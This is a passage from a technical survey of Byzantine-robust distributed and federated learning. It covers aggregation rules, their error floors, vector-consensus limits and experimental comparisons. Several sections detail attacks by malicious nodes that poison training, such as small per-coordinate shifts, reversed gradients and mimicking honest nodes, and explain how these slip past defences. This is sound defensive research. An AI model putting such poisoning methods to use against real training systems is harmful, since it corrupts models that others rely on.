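|---|---|
| Gradients sent directly | κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) |
| Worker momentum | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

(One displayed formula in the paper swaps G and B in the momentum floor, but the corollary places them correctly.) Both methods approach their floors at rate 1/√T. If the excess loss never exceeds ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²/(2μ), the rate improves to 1/T and the floor for the excess loss is the value in the table divided by μ.

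Momentum removes σ² but not G. If a node's data shift its gradient by the same amount in every round, the running average has the same shift.

The denominator comes from the part of the disagreement that grows with the gradient. If κB² reaches 1, the rule's error can be as long as the honest gradient everywhere, and no progress is certain. Putting in the smallest possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f), turns the momentum floor into

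fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

This matches a lower bound for every deterministic method, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to a separate 2023 paper by Allouah and co-authors. The bound grows without limit as f/n approaches 1/(2 + B²). With B = 1, training therefore breaks down when one third of the nodes are Byzantine, below the one-half limit for a trusted server.

The proofs do not cover this whole range. Without momentum, they hold for κB² up to nearly 1. With momentum, they require κB² < 1/56, or 1/28 with a different choice of parameters. For 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, the best possible κ is 0.125, so the proofs with momentum cover B² only up to about 0.14 or 0.29, while the lower bound rules out success only once B² reaches 8. Ruan and colleagues attribute the exact constants to their choice of parameters, so training with momentum may not need so strict a condition.

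Their experiments without attackers separate the two floors. They trained a digit classifier on 17 nodes with four screening rules. When the nodes held similar data but computed each gradient from a single image, the rules did much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum brought them about level with it. When the nodes held very different data and used 64 images at a time, momentum made almost no difference, and the rules still did worse than plain averaging.

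### A worst case with two nodes

To show that their floors cannot be improved, Ruan and colleagues use two honest nodes, no Byzantine ones and a single parameter. The losses are

ℓ₁(x) = (μ + d)x²/2 + cx and ℓ₂(x) = (μ − d)x²/2 − cx

The two losses average to μx²/2, so the best model is x = 0. Their gradients differ from the average gradient by dx + c in opposite directions. The screening rule is chosen to have the largest error that a coefficient of κ permits, so it returns the average gradient minus √κ(dx + c).

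Take μ = 1, G = 2, B = 1 and κ = 0.25. The paper's choices, d = √3Bμ/2 and c = G/2, give d = 0.87 and c = 1. With a step size of 0.5, training from the best model goes as follows:

| x | Gradient 1 | Gradient 2 | Honest average | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | −0.97 | 0.25 | −0.36 |
| 0.43 | 1.80 | −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.26 |
| … | | | | |
| 0.88 | 2.65 | −0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

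The server immediately moves away from the best model and stops at 0.88, where the rule returns zero although the honest gradient is nonzero. It has in effect minimised a different loss, (μ − √κd)x²/2 − √κcx. The squared gradient there is 0.78 and the floor formula κG²/(1 − κB²) gives 1.33, so the two agree up to a constant. Momentum changes nothing, because each node keeps sending the same gradient at that point.

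A similar construction gives the noise floor. Suppose both losses are μx²/2, and each node independently adds +σ or −σ to its gradient with equal probability. When the signs agree, the two reports are equal and the rule must return their common value. When the signs disagree, which happens half the time, the rule's output may differ from the average by √κσ, always in the same direction. The model then settles around √κσ/(2μ) instead of the minimum at 0. Momentum does help here, because it shrinks the gap between the reports and therefore the error the rule may make.

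This rule is artificial, and a rule used in practice may do better on real data. The construction proves that no analysis based on κ alone can lower the floor by more than a constant factor.

### New optimizers, messages and models

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) keeps the screening rule but changes the optimizer to Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update to have about the same strength in every direction. Honest nodes send momentum, and the server applies the screening rule to what it receives and takes a Muon step on the result. In the paper's analysis, as before, momentum damps the noise but the heterogeneity floor remains. The paper measures errors by length instead of squared length, which makes the factor multiplying the heterogeneity at least one half in the worst case, however few nodes are Byzantine. The guarantee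 for general losses then requires B to be below one half.

In their tests, 25 nodes, five of them Byzantine, trained an image classifier under an attack that adapts to the defence. Muon reached 74% accuracy, and the next best optimizer, which uses only signs, reached 41%. Byzantine nodes don't explain most of this gap, because the two optimizers reached 88% and 54% without an attack. In a fairer comparison, Muon and an optimizer that only rescales each layer's update started from the same trained model. Attacks then reduced Muon's accuracy by 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points less than the other optimizer's, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance.

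Compression makes the messages smaller. According to Ruan and colleagues, Gupta and co-authors (2025) combined it with screening and obtained the same floor, κG²/(1 − κB²), but only for full gradients, which have no sampling noise.

The floor falls only if honest messages become more alike. A server that owns the training data can make them more alike by giving the same data to several nodes. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025), the server splits the data into M parts and gives each node r of them, with any two nodes sharing r²/M parts. Each node computes a gradient for each of its parts, divides each gradient by the number of nodes that hold that part, and sends the sum. The server screens these sums as usual.

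If every node holds all the data, the honest messages are identical and the floor is zero. Partial overlap helps less. For the trimmed mean with 10% Byzantine nodes, the paper's formula gives a guarantee only if each node holds more than a third of the data. If D bounds how far the gradient of any one part can be from the average, the floor for the average squared gradient is about 1.5D² when each node holds half the data and 0.21D² when it holds 80%. These are upper bounds, so the true error may be lower, but the nodes must do the extra computation either way. Unlike momentum, the method also works when different nodes are Byzantine in each round. It can't be used with phones or hospitals that will not share their data.

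Another option is to let the nodes' models differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into a shared part that turns inputs into features and a small final layer, called the head, that each node keeps for itself. In each round, a node first fits its head to its own data, then computes a gradient for the shared part and sends its momentum to the server for screening. As training goes on, the heads fit what is specific to each node, so the gradients for the shared part differ less and less between nodes. The resulting bound has no permanent heterogeneity term, and the remaining terms shrink with more rounds or more data per node.

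This result does not contradict the lower bound, which applies to a single common model. It also depends on strong assumptions. One shared set of features must suit every honest node, training must start close to it, κ must be small, and each node must fit its head exactly.

Toso and colleagues tested the method on a ten-class image dataset, with 50 honest and five Byzantine nodes per round. Each node held images from only two classes. When the Byzantine nodes copied an honest one, accuracy on the nodes' own data rose from 46% with a common model to 88% with personal heads. Part of that gain arises because a personal head has to distinguish only the two classes its node holds. On exam scores from 139 schools, where personal heads did not simplify the task in this way, the method cut the error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

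### Honest minorities

A rule that limits the influence of unusual vectors also limits the influence of honest nodes with unusual data. If only a few hospitals treat a rare disease, the server may discard the gradients from which the model would learn to recognise it.

The tests on digit images showed that this can happen without an attacker. In the bucketing test by Karimireddy and colleagues, plain averaging reached 99% accuracy, Krum 90% and the geometric median 83%. Their earlier paper on momentum gives a case where the nodes have identical data and the noise is merely skewed. If reports follow the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, their mean is 1.5 but their median is only 1.26, and adding nodes does not close the gap.

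Every rule with a finite κ can lose accuracy when all nodes are honest. In the earlier case of n − f zeros and f ones, the rule must return 0, so if all n nodes are honest, its squared error is f/(n − f) times the variance of their reports. Ruan and colleagues credit this bound to Yang and co-authors (2025). With 100 nodes, the ratio is 0.11 for f = 10 and 0.25 for f = 20, so a designer who sets f too high out of caution loses more accuracy.

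How well the objection can be met depends on where the minority comes from. If all nodes draw from the same source and a rare class is missing from most batches, larger batches solve the problem because every node's message then reflects all the classes. Averaging over rounds should help for the same reason. However, Karimireddy and colleagues point out that larger batches do not help when the nodes hold different classes.

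In that case, it helps to blend reports instead of picking a typical one. Centered clipping, which blends them, matched plain averaging at 99% in the same test. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing also blend reports, but do so before the screening step.

However, no rule can protect a minority of f or fewer honest nodes. Suppose a model already fits everything except one rare class, which only m of the h honest nodes hold. Those m nodes send the same gradient and the other honest nodes send zero, so G is 0 and B² is (h − m)/m. With the smallest possible κ, the condition κB² < 1 becomes m > f. If m is at most f, the server cannot distinguish the nodes that hold the rare class from Byzantine nodes. If m is greater than f, at least one of the nodes sending that gradient must be honest. The condition resembles the redundancy requirements in estimation, where enough sensors had to measure each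 part of the unknown. With a larger κ, the minority must be larger. For example, with 100 nodes, f = 10 and κ = 1, more than half of the honest nodes must hold the class.

If enough nodes hold the rare data and one model can fit all the honest nodes' data at once, G is 0 and the floor disappears, at least when B is small enough. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same point about models with many more parameters than the data require. Large models may therefore work better for minorities than small ones, which have to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another.

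Average accuracy can understate an attack's damage to individual classes. When Malinovsky and colleagues tested the Muon-trained classifier without attackers, its accuracy averaged 88% across classes and was 72% on its worst class. Under the adaptive attack, the average fell to 74% and the worst class to 25%.

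## Attacks on screening and what experiments found

A bound on κ covers the most harmful vectors Byzantine nodes could send but does not describe them. Researchers have searched for such vectors by designing attacks and testing them on the screening rules.

### Large lies and small ones

A false vector that is very far from the honest ones has no effect on a rule that compares whole vectors. Krum gave the false vector (50, −50) a score thousands of times higher than that of any honest vector and did not select it. Such a vector also exposes its sender, so a server that keeps records could permanently exclude that node.

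A server cannot use distance to screen out a false vector that lies among the honest ones, because any threshold strict enough to remove it would also remove honest vectors. The attacker can push the aggregate in the same direction every round, and can push it further when the honest vectors differ more, so noisy gradients and uneven data help attackers.

Large false values can bias rules that work on each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean drops f large false values, but it also drops f honest values at the other end. Suppose 16 honest nodes send normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, and four Byzantine nodes all send huge positive values. On average, the trimmed mean is then about 0.4σ too high and the median about 0.3σ too high.

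### Small shifts in every coordinate

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that false values can have a large effect even when they are close to the honest mean. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate, then all send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation, so that many honest values lie further from the mean than the false ones (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025).

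With 25 nodes, five of them Byzantine, a shift of about σ/4 typically makes the median a false value. Eight of the 20 honest values then typically lie beyond the false ones, and together with the five false values they make up 13 of the 25. In a single round the error looks like chance, since the median of 20 honest values is typically off by about 0.28σ anyway. But random errors cancel out over many rounds, while the small bias from the shift builds up until training fails, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues call such attacks "time-coupled."

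Krum does no better, because it selects a false vector. If a model has d parameters and the noise in each is independent, two honest vectors are about 1.41σ√d apart. A false vector is only about 1.03σ√d from each honest one, and the false vectors are identical to one another. Its score is therefore about half that of an honest vector, and Krum picks the vector with the lowest score. The selected vector is closer to the honest mean than any honest vector would be, with a squared error 1/16 of the honest variance. This error is very small as measured by κ, but it points the same way in every round, and training stalls where it cancels the true gradient.

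One response was worker momentum, which shrinks the noise that hides the shift. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, describe later attacks tailored to a known rule, including one that searches for the largest shift the rule will still accept.

### Reversing the direction

Most screening rules guarantee that their output is close to the honest average g, but not that it points in the same direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits this. If g is short compared with the permitted distance, the output can point the opposite way, and the training step then increases the model's error.

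The attackers send a negative multiple of g, which can be very small. Suppose five of 25 nodes send −0.1g. The plain average is still 0.78g, which is slightly shorter than g but points in the same direction. Krum can do much worse when honest noise is large, because the false vectors are again close to the centre and identical to one another. Krum then selects one of them, and the model moves slowly in the wrong direction. Krum's original guarantee covers direction only when the noise is small compared with g. Momentum helps here as well.

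### Copying an honest node

In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all the Byzantine nodes send exact copies of one honest node's messages. No test of the messages can distinguish the copies from the original, and that node's data are counted several times.

For example, suppose ten honest nodes report +1 and ten report −1, and five Byzantine nodes copy one of the first group. The plain average moves from 0 to 0.2, but the median moves to +1 and stays there in every round. The attack therefore does the most damage to rules that pick a typical value, and only when honest nodes hold different data. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 nodes, five of them Byzantine. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

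| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Krum | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91 | 64 | 79 |
| Geometric median | 93 | 79 | 91 |
| Centered clipping | 93 | 92 | 93 |

No rule performed better than the plain average. Bucketing, which averages small random groups before screening, recovered much of the medians' lost performance, but Krum still performed far worse.

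### Why large models give attackers more room

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan because a false vector can be far from the honest ones in one coordinate without being unusually far from them overall. If honest values have standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, a false vector can hide an error of about σ√d in one coordinate. That is 1,000σ for a model with a million parameters and over 31,000σ for one with a billion.

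They argued that this leeway matters for neural networks because a network's error has many minima, some much worse than others, and an attacker could steer the model to a poor one while training still appeared to converge. Bulyan's second stage reduces the leeway to the order of σ.

Bulyan does not prevent an attacker from shifting every coordinate slightly. A shift of σ/4 in each of the d coordinates is within Bulyan's guarantee, but its total length is σ√d/4. Zhang and colleagues list Bulyan, Krum and the trimmed mean among the defences that *A Little Is Enough* can bypass.

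### An early comparison on 20 nodes

Yang and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They split the 50,000 training images at random among 20 nodes, 2,500 each, and trained a small neural network for 20,000 rounds. They ran every method ten times without Byzantine nodes and ten times with four, and averaged the results. In both cases they set the rules to tolerate f = 4 Byzantine nodes. They stopped at four because Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 nodes, so five Byzantine nodes would have required 23 in total.

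Without attackers, every screening rule did worse than plain averaging. The median and Krum lost the most accuracy, while Bulyan, the trimmed mean and Zeno (which scores gradients against an independent estimate of the true one) lost very little. With attackers, plain averaging failed completely. Among the screening rules, the median lost the most accuracy, followed by the trimmed mean and Krum. Bulyan and Zeno were the most stable.

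Yang and colleagues chose an attack in which the Byzantine nodes alternated between random values very close to zero and random positive values of up to 20. Based on earlier work, they judged it the most damaging attack for the methods they compared, but they add that nobody knows the best attack against all of them.

The choice probably influenced the ranking. In rounds with large values, the median and trimmed mean have the upward biases of 0.3σ and 0.4σ calculated above, whereas Krum and Bulyan discard the false vectors. In the other rounds, Krum is likely to select one of the near-zero vectors, which are almost identical, so the model barely moves.

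### Larger comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 settings. The strongest attacks depended on the dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, *A Little Is Enough*, the reversal attack of *Fall of Empires* and an attack that limits its total distance from honest vectors did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, the strongest included two of the simplest attacks, random noise and gradients with flipped signs.

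Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, tested seven rules against six attacks on MNIST with 20 nodes. They distributed half of the images evenly across the nodes and sorted the other half by digit before distributing them. For six of the rules, the table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, over the six attacks. The last column gives results with 70% of the images sorted instead of half.

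| Rule | f = 5 | f = 6 | f = 7 | f = 6, more uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 22 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 88 | 75 | 32 | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88 | 87 | 58 | 9 |
| Krum | 13 | 50 | 65 | 10 |
| Huber | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | 95 | 93 | 92 | 92 |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. Krum's apparent improvement with more attackers is probably chance, because its results varied greatly between runs. The variation is consistent with two runs near 94% and one complete failure.

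Wang and colleagues proposed the truncated quadratic rule, which gives no weight to any vector beyond a threshold. By contrast, the Huber rule, which they prove equivalent to centered clipping, shortens distant vectors but still lets them shift the result. If all the distant vectors lie on one side, the result moves even when the server starts from the true honest mean.

The small-shift and mimic attacks did little in these tests. With six Byzantine nodes and half of the images sorted, every rule stayed above 91% accuracy under both, probably because honest nodes sent momentum with β = 0.99. Most of the collapses came from reversed gradients. Wang and colleagues deliberately made these large in one attack, in which six Byzantine nodes out of 20 sent vectors seven times as long as the honest average. Once momentum has reduced the noise, large outliers can therefore be more dangerous than small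 shifts or mimicry for rules that only limit the influence of outliers.

Heterogeneous data was also a problem in other tests. Ruan and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, using uneven data and very small batches. Momentum improved the results under all three attacks, but every rule still did worse than training on the honest nodes alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, averaging nearby vectors before screening helped the rules they compared with their own method at moderate heterogeneity, but those rules still failed once more than 80% of the images were sorted.

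### Setting f too low or too high

In each of these tests, the rules received the right value of f or at least a safe one, but a real operator has to guess it. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied the cost of a wrong guess. Let b be the number of nodes that are actually Byzantine. If b is greater than f, a rule that is robust for f may have no finite κ, and training can diverge. If b is at most f, no rule that is robust for f can have a coefficient below

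f/(n − b − f)

and a combination of nearest-neighbour mixing and Krum comes within a constant factor of this. With b = 0, this is the f/(n − f) that a cautious designer pays when every node is honest.

They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 nodes, using the trimmed mean for screening. Byzantine nodes sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Assumed f | No Byzantine nodes, very uneven data | No Byzantine nodes, nearly even data | Four Byzantine nodes, very uneven data | Four Byzantine nodes, nearly even data |
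|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 52 | 78 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 48 | 78 | 55 | 76 |
| 5 | 47 | 78 | 50 | 76 |
| 7 | 43 | 78 | 44 | 74 |

Setting f, the assumed number of Byzantine nodes, one too low reduced accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while setting it one too high reduced accuracy by at most five. A few surviving false values were enough to ruin training. With four Byzantine nodes and f = 3, the trimmed mean keeps an extreme false value only in coordinates where all four false values have the same sign, which is one coordinate in eight. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) reports a similar failure, in which Bulyan with f = 1 did about as badly as no defence because it removed too few nodes.

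Wang and colleagues suggest assuming the largest f that a rule can handle. This does little harm when nodes hold similar data, but the table shows a loss of 22 points on very uneven data with no attackers.

The attack in this test, random noise, was mild. At f = 4 on very uneven data, accuracy was higher with four Byzantine nodes (55%) than with none (48%). Random noise falls on both sides of the honest values, so the trimmed mean discards some noise in place of honest values. An attack that pushed in one direction would not have helped in this way.

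### How far the results can be trusted

Testing a rule against one attack can show that it fails, but not that it will withstand other attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues tested centered clipping against five attacks, found that it nearly matched training without attackers, and strongly recommended it for practical use. In their reversal attack, the attackers sent vectors a tenth as long as the honest average. Wang and colleagues used much longer reversed vectors and found that the Huber rule, which is equivalent to centered clipping, reached between 32% and 82% accuracy depending on the setting, while their own rule stayed near 96%.

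Wang and colleagues' own rule may be open to the same objection. When 30% of the nodes are Byzantine, its threshold is about 1.5 times the typical distance between an honest vector and the honest mean, and false vectors just inside the threshold count in full. If they all lay on one side, they would move the result by about 0.46 of that typical distance in one step, as far as they would under clipping. None of the six attacks was designed to place false vectors this way. With six Byzantine nodes, the rule also scored slightly below Huber under the small-shift and mimic attacks, so its lead comes from attacks that send large outliers, which it was built to ignore.

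Researchers who propose a rule usually report that it outperforms earlier ones, but they choose the attacks and settings for their tests. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for example, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues let the server learn a weight for each node during training. They report that this consistently beats earlier methods in tests with five attacks and two datasets, especially when the data are very uneven and there are many attackers. Independent comparisons tend to be less favorable. *Blades* (2022) retested six rules against six attacks on three datasets and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated the rules' robustness because they tested too few settings.

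Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a dataset the reviewers consider inherently robust, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. A model that learns digits easily can tolerate a lot of bad data, so high accuracy on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will work on harder tasks.

The number of nodes also matters. Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training. In the first, up to about 100 companies or hospitals all take part in every round. In the second, the server picks a small fraction of thousands to billions of phones each round. Tests with 16 to 25 nodes resemble the first kind. An attacker would find it much harder to control 20% of all phones than four nodes out of 20, but a small random sample of phones can contain a larger share of Byzantine nodes than the whole population does.

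Most tests also use the same attack in every round. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that real attackers may change tactics when an attack isn't working, and that researchers have hardly studied this.

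## Agreeing on vectors, and why learning reduces to it

The training methods described so far rely on a trusted server that gives every node the same model. Without a server, a Byzantine node can send different vectors to different honest nodes, which then compute different updates and end up with different models. The nodes therefore need to agree on vectors, as they did on single numbers in consensus.

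### One coordinate at a time

The simplest approach is to run approximate agreement on each coordinate separately. With n ≥ 3f + 1 and messages that arrive on time, each round at least halves the range of the honest nodes' values in every coordinate, but the result can lie outside the convex hull of their vectors.

Suppose three honest robots stand on a diagonal road at (0, 0), (5, 5) and (10, 10) and want to agree on a meeting point. A Byzantine robot reports (0, 10) to all of them. With f = 1, trimming leaves 0 and 5 in the first coordinate and 5 and 10 in the second. Averaging these values sends all three honest robots to (2.5, 7.5), which is off the road.

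The road segment between the outermost robots is the convex hull of the honest positions, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. Trimming each coordinate separately guarantees only that the result lies in the smallest box around the honest vectors with sides parallel to the axes. Melnyk (2026) points out in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* that the result also depends on the choice of axes. If one axis ran along the road, the same reports would lead the robots to (5, 5), the true average.

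### Staying inside the hull

*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives the number of nodes needed to agree inside the hull when every pair of nodes has a link. If messages arrive on time, exact agreement on vectors with d components is possible if and only if n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1). If messages can take arbitrarily long, only approximate agreement is possible, and it requires n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1.

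In two dimensions with f = 1, the second condition requires five nodes. To see why four are too few, suppose three nodes hold the corners A, B and C of a triangle and the fourth is silent. The three cannot wait for the fourth, because it may be Byzantine. The node at A must also consider that the fourth may be honest but slow and hold A too, while the node claiming B is Byzantine. The honest vectors would then be A and C, so the output would have to lie on the side AC. If instead the node claiming C is Byzantine, the output must lie on AB. Only A is on both sides, so the node must keep A. The nodes at B and C must keep their vectors for the same reason, so the three never get closer.

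In d dimensions, the triangle becomes a shape with d + 1 corners, so d + 2 nodes are too few. For larger f, each node in the example stands for a group of f nodes.

This rules out the hull condition for machine learning. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million nodes to tolerate a single Byzantine one, and with 100 nodes the model could have at most 97 parameters. For networks with missing links, the exact requirement is unsettled even in two dimensions, because the necessary condition proved in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) is weaker than the sufficient one.

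For low-dimensional problems such as meeting points, the hull condition is practical. Each node computes the safe area, the region common to the convex hulls of all groups of n − f received vectors. One of those groups contains only honest vectors, so every point of the safe area is in the honest hull. The MidExtremes method moves each node to the midpoint between the two most distant points of its safe area, which multiplies the honest spread by at most √(7/8) ≈ 0.935 per round. Melnyk's newer method moves each node to the centre of the smallest ball around the safe area, which lowers the factor to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Shrinking the spread a thousandfold then takes at most 20 rounds instead of 104.

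### Averaging agreement

Learning does not need the hull condition, because training with an update slightly outside the honest hull can still work well. What matters is how far the update is from the honest average. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, therefore define a different problem, averaging agreement. Let D be the largest distance between two honest starting vectors. An algorithm solves the problem with constant C if, for any whole number N chosen in advance, it meets two conditions:

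- Agreement: no two honest outputs are more than D/2ᴺ apart.
- Averaging: the average of the honest outputs is within C·D of the average of the honest starting vectors.

For algorithms that use randomness, the same bounds apply to the expected squared distances.

In the road example, D is 14.1 and the robots end up 3.5 from the honest average, so they meet the averaging condition for any C of 0.25 or more. An algorithm that stays inside the hull has C ≤ 1, because no two points in the hull are more than D apart. Averaging agreement is therefore the easier problem, and the number of nodes it needs does not depend on d.

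### The equivalence theorem

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement is as hard as Byzantine-resilient learning without a server. An algorithm for either problem can be converted into an algorithm for the other with almost the same constant C.

In their learning problem, each honest node has its own data and loss. K is the largest distance between the gradients of two honest nodes at the same model, taken over all models. It serves the same purpose as G did for training through a server, but it measures the largest gap between honest nodes rather than a typical one. For any tolerance δ, the honest nodes must end with models within δ of one another, and the gradient of the average honest loss, taken at the average of those models, must have norm at most (1 + δ)CK. Both bounds are on root-mean-square values.

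To turn an agreement algorithm into a learning algorithm, all honest nodes start from the same model. In round t, they do the following:

1. Each node computes a gradient on its own data.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N large enough to reduce their spread to 1/t of its size.
3. Each node moves its model against the vector it obtained.
4. The nodes run averaging agreement on the models, with N = 1, which halves their spread.

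At the end, the nodes use a shared random seed to pick one round and return their models from that round.

The first agreement, on gradients, makes the nodes' steps nearly identical even if their data differ. The second, on models, keeps the small remaining differences from adding up, so the models get closer as training goes on. Each agreement may shift the average a little. The shift in the average model vanishes as the models get closer, but the shift in the average gradient can stay as large as CK, because the honest gradients differ by up to K even at the same model. This leaves an error floor, as in training through a server. If all nodes draw their data from the same source, K is zero, so the floor disappears and the nodes can skip the agreement on gradients.

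The proof does not require convex losses, so it applies to neural networks. It assumes smooth, non-negative losses, gradient noise of bounded variance, a known upper bound on the starting loss, and batches that grow during training. The number of rounds is of order 1/δ³, so halving the tolerance δ takes eight times as many rounds.

The converse has a much shorter proof. Suppose the nodes have a learning algorithm and need to agree on vectors xⱼ. Node j uses the loss ½‖θ − xⱼ‖², where θ is the model. Its gradient is θ − xⱼ, so the gradients of two nodes differ by the distance between their vectors, and K = D. The gradient of the average loss is θ minus the honest average. A learning algorithm that brings the norm of this gradient to at most (1 + δ)CK therefore brings the models within (1 + δ)CD of the honest average, which is the averaging condition. Choosing δ small enough also meets the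 agreement condition.

The theorem carries over the constant C, but each training step now includes several rounds of messages, and the number of rounds grows with t. The theorem also gives no guarantee when K is infinite, as it is for two nodes with losses x²/2 and 3x²/2.

### Limits for any algorithm

Because the two problems are equivalent, impossibility results for agreement also apply to learning. The reduction from agreement to learning uses very simple losses, so these limits do not come from the difficulty of training neural networks.

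When messages can take arbitrarily long, no algorithm works for n ≤ 3f. Suppose one honest node starts at 0 and another at 10, and the messages between them are delayed. A Byzantine node reports 0 to the first and 10 to the second. The first node has seen only zeros, and the silent node may be Byzantine. If it is, D is 0 and the first node must output 0. By the same reasoning the second must output 10, so the two never agree.

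The constant C also cannot be below 2f/h, where h is the number of honest nodes. Suppose n = 10 and f = 1, with seven honest nodes holding 0 and two holding 1. The Byzantine node sends 0, and one of the two 1s is delayed. The seven nodes at 0 each see eight 0s and one 1. That 1 may be false and the missing vector may be another 0. All honest nodes may therefore hold 0, so these seven must output 0, and the other honest nodes must end up close to them. But the honest average is 2/9 and D is 1, so C cannot be below 2/9, which is 2f/h. For learning, this means no algorithm can guarantee a gradient shorter than 2f/h times K.

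If messages arrive on time, the corresponding bound is f/h, so delays double the unavoidable error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a trusted server removes the need to agree on models but not the limits that apply when messages are delayed. A server that cannot wait for everyone has to act on n − f reports, f of which may be false.

### Two algorithms and their cost

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for averaging agreement with delayed messages. One has a small error and the other tolerates as many Byzantine nodes as possible.

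The first repeats minimum-diameter averaging. In each round, a node waits for n − f vectors and averages the n − 2f of them whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. With 100 nodes and f = 10, it waits for 90 vectors and averages 80. At least 80 of the 90 are honest, so the chosen 80 are at most D apart, and any false vector among them is within D of an honest one.

In the same example, the groups chosen by two honest nodes can differ in 10 false vectors, which are up to 2D apart, and in 20 honest vectors, which are up to D apart. The averages of the two groups therefore differ by at most (10 × 2D + 20 × D)/80 = D/2, so the nodes converge. In general, the bound is 4f/(n − 2f) times D, and this factor is below 1 only if n ≥ 6f + 1. For n ≤ 6f, El-Mhamdi and colleagues construct an attack that keeps two groups of honest nodes apart.

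For 100 nodes, the proof gives C = 0.69 with f = 10, about three times the lower bound of 0.22. With f = 1 it gives C = 0.032, against a lower bound of 0.020. Searching for the closest group is as slow as it is for a server. In a faster variant, which needs n ≥ 7f + 1, each node drops the f vectors furthest from its own and averages the rest, much as W-MSR uses a node's own number as the reference point.

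The second algorithm, RB-TM, combines reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean and needs only n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes, the fewest possible. In reliable broadcast, nodes relay one another's messages so that a Byzantine node cannot get two different vectors accepted. A further exchange ensures that any two honest nodes have at least n − f vectors in common. Each node then takes the trimmed mean of every coordinate, and the process repeats. In each round, the range of the honest nodes' values in each coordinate shrinks to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size, which is one eighth for n = 100 and f = 10.

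The drawback is a larger error. The proven constant is 4f/√h, or 4.2 in the same example, while any method that stays in the hull has C ≤ 1. The box is again the cause, because its diagonal can be much longer than the distance between any two honest vectors. If each of h honest vectors has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, any two are 1.41 apart, but the diagonal of the box around them is √h.

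According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, when messages arrive on time, n ≥ 4f + 1 is enough for the first algorithm and n ≥ 2f + 1 for the second. The second bound depends on every node receiving the same vector from each sender. Without signatures, guaranteeing that requires n ≥ 3f + 1, as in the generals' problem.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the slowdown on image classifiers with up to 23 million parameters, using ten nodes and f = 1, against a baseline in which all nodes exchange updates and average them. Minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower in the version for identical data and almost three times slower in the version for different data. RB-TM was more than ten times slower because of its extra messages, and its version for different data took twice as long as the one for identical data. Small models slowed down most, because ordinary training left much of the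 network's capacity unused and the extra rounds filled it. In a separate run with seven nodes, the fewest that minimum-diameter averaging allows for f = 1, both algorithms learned about as much per pass through the data as the baseline. They report no attacks in these tests.

### Which region the output should lie in

Averaging agreement measures an algorithm by its worst case for a given D. Since 2025, several papers have examined whether other conditions on the output would give better guarantees for machine learning. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (2016) had already proposed letting the output lie up to a distance δ outside the honest hull.

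All such regions can be much larger than the uncertainty about the honest average. Suppose f = 1 and 100 nodes report numbers, half of them 0 and half 1. The honest average must lie between about 0.495 and 0.505, but the honest hull, the honest box and the smallest ball around the honest numbers are all the interval from 0 to 1, because the three regions are the same in one dimension.

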